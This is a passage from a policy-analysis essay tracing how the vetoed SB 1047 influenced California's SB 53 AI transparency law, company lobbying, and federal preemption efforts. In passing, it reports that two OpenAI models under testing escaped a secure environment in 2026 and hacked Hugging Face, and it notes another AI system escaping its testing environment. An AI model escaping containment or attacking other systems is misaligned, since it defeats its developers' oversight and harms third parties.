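After the veto, Wiener needed to know what kind of bill Newsom would accept, and the group's report may have changed his view. It was the best public evidence because it came from the governor's own experts. Wiener said he had designed SB 53 to align with the group's findings, according to KQED's *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

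The timing fits this explanation. The March draft already argued for transparency, so Wiener could have expanded his bill in the spring if he had only needed persuading. He waited for the finished report, which carried more authority. But he may have waited for other reasons. He had said in January that he might add the recommendations later, and comments could still have changed them. Congress had also dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws about a week before his July amendments, which made a bigger bill more worthwhile.

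### Cover for the governor

The group could also have helped by making it easier for Newsom to do what he already wanted. Research on other governments suggests that this is common. Christina Boswell, in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), argued that public bodies often value experts for the authority they lend to decisions, as well as for what they know. Amy Zegart, in *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), found that US presidents create some commissions to provide information, some to build public support for their plans, and some to bring rival interests to an agreement.

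Newsom's group did some of each, but he had an unusually clear need for political support because lobbyists could accuse him of signing a weaker copy of the bill he had vetoed. In his signing message, he described SB 53 as the product of a process he had started. He credited the experts he had called on "last fall" and mentioned neither SB 1047 nor the veto.

The message is good evidence that Newsom found the report useful, but much weaker evidence that it changed his decision. A governor who signs a bill will naturally credit his own experts, and Newsom would probably have done so even if he had made up his mind before they reported.

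Even if the report only gave Newsom political cover, it could still have helped SB 53 become law. If he liked the idea of a transparency law but feared looking inconsistent, he might have refused to sign one without the report. If he was going to sign anyway, the report just made his decision more comfortable to announce. His public statements are compatible with both possibilities.

The report made it easier for Newsom to defend signing SB 53, but it did not commit him to signing. It could also have helped him defend another veto. He could have accurately written that the bill ignored his experts' warning about company size, lacked the independent checks they favoured and did not have their endorsement.

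### A text for every side

By September 2025, people on both sides were quoting the report. According to CalMatters' transcript, Adam Billen of Encode told the Assembly committee that agreement on the bill had come from expert feedback, "in particular" from the governor's group. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice. The committee's staff quoted the report in support of the bill's rules on safety plans, incidents, whistleblowers and internal use of models.

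The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued against SB 53 by quoting the working group's caution that small companies can build risky models and that thresholds based on a developer's size "may inadvertently ignore key players". SB 53 was open to this objection because it used a revenue threshold.

But the report also offers some support for a revenue threshold. The working group wrote, in a passage the trade groups did not quote, that exempting small businesses by revenue or number of employees may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage start-ups. The committee had given that aim when it added the exemption in July. The working group had advised matching thresholds to their purposes, and each side used the part of that advice that supported its position.

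On another point, the trade groups misused the report. They objected to requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used internally, and claimed that the working group "warns against this level of disclosure". The passage they quoted is about revealing specific vulnerabilities before anyone can fix them. Elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies could share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government kept it secure. SB 53 makes the summaries confidential.

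Quoting the report did not guarantee success. The trade groups did not get the revenue threshold removed, and supporters of independent audits lost that requirement even though the group's general advice supported it. Negotiators set the report aside when it conflicted with what they were prepared to accept.

This is good evidence for Weiss's idea of research as ammunition. She did not think such use was necessarily bad, as long as everyone had access to the same findings. The group published its draft and final reports, so anyone could check a quotation against them, and the reports do not support the trade groups' claim about disclosure.

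The working group's report affected the debate over SB 53 even though all sides quoted it. The trade groups asked for the bill to be "better aligned" with the report's findings. That made it hard for them to argue that the state should do nothing, because the report favoured disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

### How strong the path is

The working group is very strongly linked to the veto. Newsom announced both in the same press release, and he would have had little reason to commission this report if he had signed SB 1047 or if the bill had died in committee. His administration had worked with Stanford and Berkeley on AI since 2023, so he might have asked for some other study, but that study probably would not have answered the same question in time for the 2025 session.

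The link between the report and the July amendments is also strong. Wiener acted within three weeks, he and the sponsors credited the group, and parts of the new text followed the report closely. The main duties could have come from SB 1047 and companies' voluntary commitments, so the group probably had more influence on the decision to add those duties than on what they required.

The report's effect on Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is plausible but much harder to establish. He praised the report, and his administration negotiated over a bill presented as carrying it out. But negotiators weakened that bill in ways that went against the group's advice, which suggests the report alone was not enough to secure his signature.

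Turning the report into law also depended on a bill being ready. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), Jordan Tama found that US national security commissions were more likely to lead to reform when a crisis had created demand for it. California had no such crisis in June 2025, but it did have Wiener's bill, which had already passed the Senate. Without that bill, legislators would have had to start from the report in 2026, and they might not have passed a law before Newsom left office.

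## Why did some AI companies change their positions?

Only one large AI developer, Anthropic, backed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, and Anthropic had already given SB 1047 cautious support. The bigger change came from companies that had publicly fought SB 1047 but said much less about SB 53. If SB 1047's defeat caused that change, it helped SB 53 by reducing opposition that might have stopped it. But the companies had other reasons to object less, mainly that SB 53 required little they were not already doing.

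### Positions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047, and Wiener adopted some of them in August 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to techyes' *California SB 1047 AI safety bill passed state assembly governor Newsom signature*. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent lawmakers letters of concern, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

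The table combines these statements with the positions that organisations registered with Assembly committees in July 2024 and September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed the bill on 8 September |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked in August for an exemption; supported the law once Newsom had signed it |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | No registered position |
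| Meta | Registered "concerns" | No registered position; praised the law once Newsom had signed it |
| xAI | No registered position, though its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill | No registered position |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | No registered position |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Opposed | Opposed |

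Anthropic endorsed SB 53 four days before the Assembly voted and three weeks before Newsom signed it, so its endorsement could have influenced both decisions. A Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation on the day of the signing, too late to affect either decision. KQED presented this as a sign that other developers had come to support Wiener's effort, but Meta had not registered its support while the outcome was undecided. A company gives up almost nothing by praising a law after a governor has signed it, and may earn some goodwill.

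### OpenAI's request for an exemption

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was in the Assembly. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention SB 53 by number. He asked California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Either would have been enough, although some press coverage described this as a request to answer only to federal standards.

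By Lehane's account, OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to letting a federal centre evaluate its models. It would therefore have satisfied California's law without doing anything new. The federal option was especially generous because Lehane did not say that an agreement had to require published safety plans, incident reports or whistleblower protections. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote on X that he found the company's talk of harmonising rules "very disingenuous". Transformer reported that he suspected OpenAI simply wanted fewer bills.

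Lehane also warned that a liability regime could drive small developers out of the state, although SB 53 did not contain one. He may have been trying to prevent late additions to the bill, or still arguing against SB 1047.

OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of the state's own rules, but only if it is at least as strict. A company cannot qualify by signing the European code. It is unclear whether Lehane's letter influenced this provision.

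### Counting the opponents

Registered opposition fell from 177 organisations to nine. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's list for SB 1047 in July 2024, which CalMatters reproduces, has 173 opponents once duplicates are removed, plus four that would have dropped their opposition if Wiener had amended the bill. The corresponding figures for SB 53 in September 2025 are five and four. (The San Francisco Public Press's figure of 165 for SB 1047 is slightly lower, but the difference hardly matters here.)

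Most of the groups that disappeared from the opposition were not the kind of AI developers either bill was meant to regulate. Well over a hundred of SB 1047's opponents were individual technology companies, mostly start-ups. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, wrote to the committee on behalf of dozens of them. Their names made the opposition look broad, but many probably joined because one well-connected investor asked them to.

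The fall in registered opposition looks less dramatic when the bills are compared at a similar age. In April 2024, about two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, a Senate committee recorded nine opponents. The Assembly committee also recorded nine for SB 53 in September 2025, about two months after its transparency provisions became public. The gap arose because opponents of SB 1047 then organised a much larger campaign. Still, SB 53 was about to reach the governor when the Assembly committee made its count, so anyone who badly wanted to stop it had good reason to register.

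All nine of SB 53's remaining opponents were business associations, which let companies oppose a bill without putting their names on it. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of such groups wrote that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, so it was speaking partly for AI developers. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which asked for changes to SB 53. Their absence from the list of opponents does not show they liked the bill.

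The associations did become more polite. In 2024 the California Chamber's coalition had written that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair SB 1047. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) quoted one of the group's directors as saying legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies". A year later the California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for improving SB 53 and proposed edits, including a statement that a developer is not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. But none of the major trade groups supported the bill, and some still opposed it outright.

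### A cheaper bill

SB 53's lighter burden on companies best explains why they objected less. Y Combinator had four main complaints about SB 1047: that it made developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models, that its computing threshold was arbitrary, that its shutdown requirement might amount to a ban on open-source AI, and that its language was vague. Wiener left liability and the shutdown requirement out of SB 53, and the other two complaints are minor when developers' main duty is to publish a document.

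Google's objection no longer applied either. Google had told the Assembly that developers cannot foresee or prevent every misuse of their models, so it was unreasonable to hold them accountable for such misuse. Under SB 53, a large developer is accountable for its own disclosures and promises, which it can control. The maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can incur it.

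Start-ups had even less to fear from SB 53. SB 1047 would not have regulated most of them directly, but many build products on models that larger companies release, and they worried that those companies would release fewer. SB 53 did not raise the same concern because it does not ban releases. Without that concern among start-ups, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz would have struggled to repeat their 2024 campaign, even if they had wanted to.

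SB 53's lower cost to companies explains why they stopped objecting, but not why Anthropic endorsed the bill and wrote to the legislature in its favour. Google, by contrast, could accept the bill and took no registered position.

### Safety plans that companies already had

The duties in SB 53 resembled what the leading companies were already doing. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its endorsement that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many rivals followed. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it tests models and adds safeguards as the models become more capable, and similar policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The bill's sponsors used the same argument to reassure legislators. In a letter quoted in the Senate's floor analysis, the Secure AI Project and its allies called the new requirements "minimal" compared with what companies did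 voluntarily.

Anthropic's later conduct fits its claim. It published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, almost two weeks before the law took effect, and was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). A company that had to build its safety procedures from scratch would probably have needed longer.

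The European Union had also begun to turn these practices into obligations. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. The Act's default threshold for these is 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's, so any model that exceeds California's threshold also exceeds the EU's.

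Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework, report on their models to the EU's AI Office and tell it about serious incidents. Transformer reported in September 2025 that most frontier developers, though not Meta, had signed the code, and that it did not require companies to publish their frameworks or model reports in full.

A company that had signed therefore already had to do most of the expensive work. It had to decide which dangers to test for, run the tests, plan its safeguards and record all this, whatever California did. SB 53 mainly added publication, reports to the state and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These duties require some lawyers and staff, but no new research programme. The larger burden is that outsiders can compare a published plan with what the company does.

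Low added cost was not enough to produce support for SB 53, since companies that had signed the European code did not consistently favour the bill more than Meta, which had refused to sign. Anthropic had signed the code and supported the bill. OpenAI was also signing the code but asked for an exemption from the bill. Google had signed the code and xAI had signed its safety chapter, but neither registered a position on SB 53. Meta, for which California's law may have added the most cost, praised it as soon as it became law.

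OpenAI's Lehane argued that the European code already imposed requirements like those California was considering, so complying with both would be redundant. Anthropic instead argued that California's requirements were reasonable because companies already met them. Both companies could tolerate SB 53 because they already had safety plans, but that doesn't explain why only Anthropic wanted it.

### Why want a law that requires what you already do?

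Anthropic gave a plausible reason for backing SB 53. Without the law, it wrote, companies building increasingly powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A developer that delays a release to finish its tests falls behind one that skips them. If the law makes both publish a safety plan and follow it, the careful developer is at less of a disadvantage.

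This argument deserves some trust because it reveals a commercial interest. A company trying only to look public-spirited would have less reason to mention that the law would constrain its competitors. That interest may also explain why companies with similar safety plans might differ in their support, since a company that markets itself as careful has more to lose if precautions remain optional.

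OpenAI reached a similar position a year later, after two models it was testing escaped a secure environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and in August it asked California to make developers monitor models during training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By then OpenAI had also backed stronger versions of the law in New York and Illinois.

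Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI's new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. That gave OpenAI a reason to want competitors to bear the same burden. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rules requiring such safeguards could become a "moat" protecting established firms from newer ones, though he thought the safeguards might also be necessary. The moat argument is weaker for SB 53 as it passed in 2025, because its heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, so most of the rivals it burdens are large companies.

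Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also changed his position. He had criticised SB 1047 in 2024, but after the hack he called for a law forcing AI firms to disclose such attacks. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had reasons to want stronger rules in 2026 that were unrelated to SB 1047's defeat.

### What SB 1047 may have taught them

Anthropic's letter to the legislature is the best direct evidence that SB 1047 affected a company's position on SB 53. Anthropic wrote that its support followed "careful consideration of the lessons learned" from the earlier bill. It used the same words in its public announcement, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence.

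The letter does not list the lessons, but its complaint about SB 1047's technical mandates suggests that Anthropic had come to see disclosure as a better basis for a law than detailed rules. Anthropic had little reason to accept a milder bill out of fear of SB 1047, since it had judged that even the stricter bill was probably worthwhile.

A letter of support is also lobbying, so a company chooses reasons that will persuade the letter's readers. In September 2025, legislators and Governor Newsom wanted to hear that SB 53 was unlike SB 1047 and that it followed the advice of Newsom's working group. Anthropic made both points. Its reasons are more useful as evidence where someone can check them against its behaviour. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic had published a safety policy and had supported a stronger bill, but they cannot check whether thinking about SB 1047 changed its mind about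 SB 53.

If companies accepted SB 53 to avoid a stricter law, those that had disliked SB 1047 most should have been the keenest to settle for a mild one, since settling would make another strict bill less likely. But OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz did not endorse SB 53 while it was before the legislature. They may have preferred a mild law to a strict one and still hoped for no law at all.

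It is also unclear why a defeated bill would threaten companies much, since Newsom had just shown that he would veto a strict bill. If they feared another one, it was because the legislature had passed SB 1047, or because Newsom would leave office in January 2027 and his successor might be less accommodating. By this reasoning, the veto reduced the pressure on companies to compromise.

### Hoping for a national rule

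Companies that operate nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and a mild California law could serve as a model for a federal one. Anthropic wrote that federal rules would be best but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". After the signing of SB 53, its co-founder Jack Clark again called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI now calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard.

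The companies' preference for a national rule cannot by itself explain why they changed positions, because they held it in both 2024 and 2025. The California Chamber's coalition cited this preference in opposing SB 1047 in August 2024. OpenAI (2025) cited it again when it published its letter to Newsom, warning of a patchwork of rules from 1,000 state bills.

Not everyone believed that OpenAI's real objection to SB 1047 was that it was a state bill rather than a federal one. In 2024, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a commentary on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed testing this by asking whether OpenAI would support an identical bill in Congress, with federal agencies in charge. If not, the company was objecting to the rules themselves. Congress never voted on such a bill, but OpenAI later supported state laws in New York and Illinois, which shows that it could accept state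 regulation when it liked the content or saw a route to a national standard.

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress in July 2025. Companies that could no longer count on Congress to block state laws had more reason to help write one they could accept. Anthropic's remark about Washington is consistent with this explanation, although the company had supported a California bill before anyone proposed the moratorium.

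### Did company support win the signature?

Anthropic's endorsement probably had only a small effect on Newsom's decision. On 5 September, three days before Anthropic announced its support, Dean Ball put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 at 75%. If the endorsement raised that to a hypothetical 85%, then given that Newsom signed, the chance that he did so because of the endorsement would be about 12% (10 divided by 85). Even if the endorsement had made his signature certain, that chance would be only 25%. Ball's estimate was one person's guess, but he had no obvious reason to overstate the bill's chances.

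Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047 was probably worth signing, but he vetoed it. One developer's qualified support was not enough to persuade him when OpenAI, Google and Meta had all objected.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after legislators had made their last amendments on 5 September. It still wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, a power that the final amendments had just taken away from the Attorney General. Anthropic therefore backed a bill that was weaker than it said it wanted and already looked likely to become law, rather than withholding its support to win the last concessions.

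Anthropic's earlier, less public help may have mattered more. Clark said after the signing that the company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table". He had an interest in saying so, but Wiener's spokesman confirmed that Anthropic gave technical assistance. If that work made the text easier for other developers to accept, it had already improved the odds before Ball made his estimate, and the calculation above would not include that effect.

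Newsom benefited most from the lack of a public fight with the large developers, which was mainly due to how little SB 53 required of them. His 2024 veto of SB 1047 had pleased OpenAI, Google and Meta, but by September 2025 a veto of SB 53 would have disappointed Anthropic and pleased mainly trade associations, several of which were asking only for amendments.

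## How did the fight over federal preemption affect SB 53?

In May and June 2025, while SB 53 was moving through the legislature, Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws. The US Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July, and eight days later Wiener announced SB 53's transparency duties. The moratorium's defeat kept a law like SB 53 enforceable, but it probably wasn't why Wiener expanded the bill.

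### How preemption works

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal statutes, treaties and regulations that agencies issue with authority from Congress override any state law that conflicts with them. Congress can also specify in a statute which state laws it overrides. A president cannot void a state law by executive order, because such an order only directs the federal government's own work.

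When Congress overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with its own. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them, which raised a constitutional question. In a 2018 case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress can regulate businesses but cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. Defenders of a moratorium could answer that it did regulate businesses, by giving AI companies a right to operate free of state rules. Hung (2026) examines the House version in light of this doctrine and argues that Washington should cooperate with states on AI instead of stopping them from regulating it. No court had to decide the question, because the moratorium never became law.

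### The moratorium and its defeat

House Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May 2025. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An exception for laws that made AI easier to develop or use might have saved SB 53's plan for CalCompute, but not its requirements for safety plans and incident reports.

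Senate Republicans wanted to pass the budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws did not fit that limit well by itself, so Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal money for internet infrastructure, Duffy reported for CNN in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*. California could presumably have kept its AI laws by giving up the money.

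The moratorium's supporters included the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. It was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, as the legal blog Inside Privacy reported.

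Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. The compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

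Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after his compromise collapsed, and he later vowed to revive the idea, according to Tran.

SB 53 benefited from the senators' objections, though these also had little to do with frontier models. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws or worried about the internet grants. The Markup (2025) described concerns about deepfake videos, jobs and the rights of state governments. Blackburn's main concerns were children's safety online and privacy. If her compromise had held, Congress might have met those concerns and still blocked laws like SB 53 until 2030.

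### Did the vote lead Wiener to expand the bill?

Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July, a week after the Senate vote and three weeks after the working group published its final report on 17 June. Either event could have prompted the amendments, and the dates alone don't show which did.

Other evidence suggests that the report prompted the July changes. Wiener had said in January that he might add the group's recommendations to his bill, months before the House voted for a moratorium. Parts of the July text follow the report closely, and his staff probably began drafting them before the Senate vote, which came only a week earlier. The Assembly privacy committee also took up the bill in mid-July, so Wiener had to add major new duties by then if he wanted the committee to examine them that year, whatever happened in Washington.

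The pending moratorium did not stop New York's legislature from passing the RAISE Act, its own frontier safety bill, on 12 June 2025, when the moratorium was still in the budget bill. Wiener could have pressed ahead too, but he might have added less to SB 53 or struggled to interest colleagues in duties that the state could not enforce.

The Senate vote helped SB 53 greatly compared with what would have happened if Congress had passed the moratorium. SB 53's main duties would then have been unenforceable, or California would have had to give up federal money to enforce them, and Newsom would have had much less reason to negotiate over the text. But the vote only returned California to where it had been in April, before the moratorium was proposed. The fight as a whole therefore helped SB 53 only if it produced something new, such as a stronger motive for the state to act.

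### A matter of principle, and a gap to fill

The fight may have given California's Democrats a motive to support SB 53. After a Republican House voted to suspend their state's AI laws, supporting the bill was also a way to defend California's right to govern itself. A governor with national ambitions had an additional reason to be seen defending it. This could have made little difference in the legislature, because most Democrats there had voted for the much stricter SB 1047 before anyone in Congress tried to stop them.

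Newsom's own explanation is less combative than this account would suggest. His signing message did not mention the moratorium. He wrote that California could offer a blueprint "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework", and that overseeing AI safety involves joint work with the federal government. His office was blunter, citing "the failure of the federal government" to enact sensible AI policy and saying that SB 53 "fills this gap".

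Congress had not passed an AI safety law in 2024 either, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and he wrote then that its inaction might justify a California-only approach. The lack of a federal law therefore cannot by itself explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. But federal oversight had weakened between the two decisions. Under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, developers training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, the largest developers would have faced fewer American safety rules than they did when he vetoed SB 1047.

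### Penalties and the patchwork argument

The federal threat continued after the moratorium's defeat. In July 2025, as Tran describes, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that proposed penalising states for enacting AI rules. Newsom therefore had to consider whether signing SB 53 would cost California federal money, but there is little sign that this influenced him. The September cuts would have been an odd response to that risk, because removing independent audits reduces the burden on companies but would hardly satisfy an administration that objected to state AI rules in general.

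The industry's complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws, which OpenAI repeated when it asked Newsom for an exemption in August, probably had more effect. A legislator can answer this complaint by making a state law easy to combine with other rules, and SB 53 does so. It stops California's cities and counties from adding their own requirements, imposes requirements similar to those companies face in Europe, and lets a federal rule substitute for part of the state's.

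### The federal-equivalence clause

The clause applies to reports of critical safety incidents. First, the Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must include dealing with catastrophic risk. A developer that then declares it will follow the federal rule no longer has to file a separate report with the state, but if it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law.

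SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. If a federal agency set the same deadlines, the office could let companies report only to that agency. The office would have good reason to refuse if the agency allowed 90 days. Because the clause covers guidance documents, it could apply even if Congress never passed an AI law.

The clause lets California accept federal measures in place of its own only for incident reporting, as Newsom said. A company that followed a federal rule on safety plans would still have to publish a frontier AI framework under SB 53. Tran calls the clause "cooperative AI federalism" and makes it sound broader than it is by writing that California can accept federal measures as satisfying "state requirements". Newsom asked the legislature to align the rest of the law with any future federal standards, "all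 while maintaining the high bar" that SB 53 set.

The clause applies only when federal and state rules exist side by side. If Congress preempts SB 53, California will have no requirement of its own to waive. The clause did give Newsom a reply to companies that complained of duplicate rules, and the state gave up very little by including it, because in September 2025 there was no federal rule to designate.

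### Did SB 1047 provoke the push for preemption?

SB 1047 might have hurt SB 53 by alarming technology companies so much that they turned to Congress for protection. The timing is consistent with this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" moratorium on new AI rules in May 2024, the month in which California's Senate passed SB 1047. Some of the same companies were involved in both fights. Meta had sent California legislators its concerns about SB 1047, and a year later it was among the moratorium's main backers.

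But supporters of preemption had many reasons besides SB 1047. Colorado's governor signed a broad bill against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, and unlike SB 1047, it became law. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a MultiState count cited by S&P Global. Supporters usually cite this growing number of laws when they argue for preemption in public, and they could have done so without SB 1047. The argument isn't specific to AI either. Hung compares the moratorium with earlier disputes over state and federal power in telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy.

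The moratorium's wording also suggests that its drafters were not mainly worried about another SB 1047. They could have limited it to frontier models, but they also covered automated decision systems, including the software companies use to screen job applicants, which SB 1047 did not address.

SB 1047 was therefore probably one of several influences, and not the largest. As with the super PACs, any influence it had came from its passage through the legislature, not from the veto.

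### The executive order of December 2025

After Newsom signed SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried again to block the enforcement of state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language in November 2025. That attempt failed too, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead.

Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and set conditions that could deny those states some remaining broadband grants, much as the Senate's moratorium would have done. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal standard for Congress to enact.

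SB 53 remained in force. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained a week later that state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts against them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about California's and New York's frontier laws in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

Colorado's was the only state law Trump named in the order, according to the law firm Baker Botts. But he also asked the Commerce Department to look for laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures, and compelled disclosure is the core of SB 53. The department had until 11 March 2026 to publish its list, and it is unclear whether SB 53 was on it. That month, S&P Global reported that two members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, had argued in a letter that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national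 regulator". The same complaint would apply to California, where most of the companies are based.

According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the Equal Protection Clause. This argument does not threaten SB 53, which does not address discrimination. A First Amendment challenge, which the working group had warned about, would be a greater threat.

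Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one in May 2026, but the order did not deter states in general. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). New York and Illinois both enacted frontier safety laws after Newsom signed SB 53.

### Model and target

Federal lawmakers have copied SB 53 and tried to override it, often in the same bill. Biometric Update reported that in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's rules for frontier models "closely track" those of California, New York and Illinois. In July the two representatives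 introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Size of catastrophe | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures | Same figures |
| Who must publish a frontier AI framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
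| Independent checks | None required | Licensed verifiers, every six months | Annual audits, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest developers |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | No harm required for an incident to be reportable | Reportable without any harm |
| Effect on state laws | – | Blocks laws on AI model development for three years | Blocks new state duties on catastrophic risk, with no end date |

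The wording is similar too. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier AI framework includes "documented technical and organizational protocols", the five words that SB 53 shares with SB 1047. So a phrase from the bill Newsom vetoed has reached Congress, almost certainly through SB 53.

Both federal bills would also restore requirements that California's negotiators gave up in 2025, including independent audits and the reporting of stolen model weights even if no one has been hurt. The FRONTIER Act would go further than SB 53 by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and then for renewable 90-day periods. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that senators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers and a federal power to block the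 release of unsafe models in September 2026. SB 1047 had included a duty of care and a ban on releasing dangerous models.

These proposals can't easily be credited to SB 1047, because duties of care are common in American law and Congress had newer reasons for concern. When Erin Houchin of Indiana and her fellow sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, she pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Still, the proposals show that lawmakers were willing to consider SB 1047's main ideas after the veto, at least once circumstances changed.

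In exchange for these federal rules, states would lose laws like SB 53. Trahan's office said that the June draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The FRONTIER Act prohibits states from imposing "new substantive obligations" over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). California could not then strengthen SB 53, even if Congress later let the federal rules fall behind the technology.

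Advocates disagreed about whether the trade was worth making. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. His group later objected that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, while the market for independent verifiers it relies on would take years to build. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

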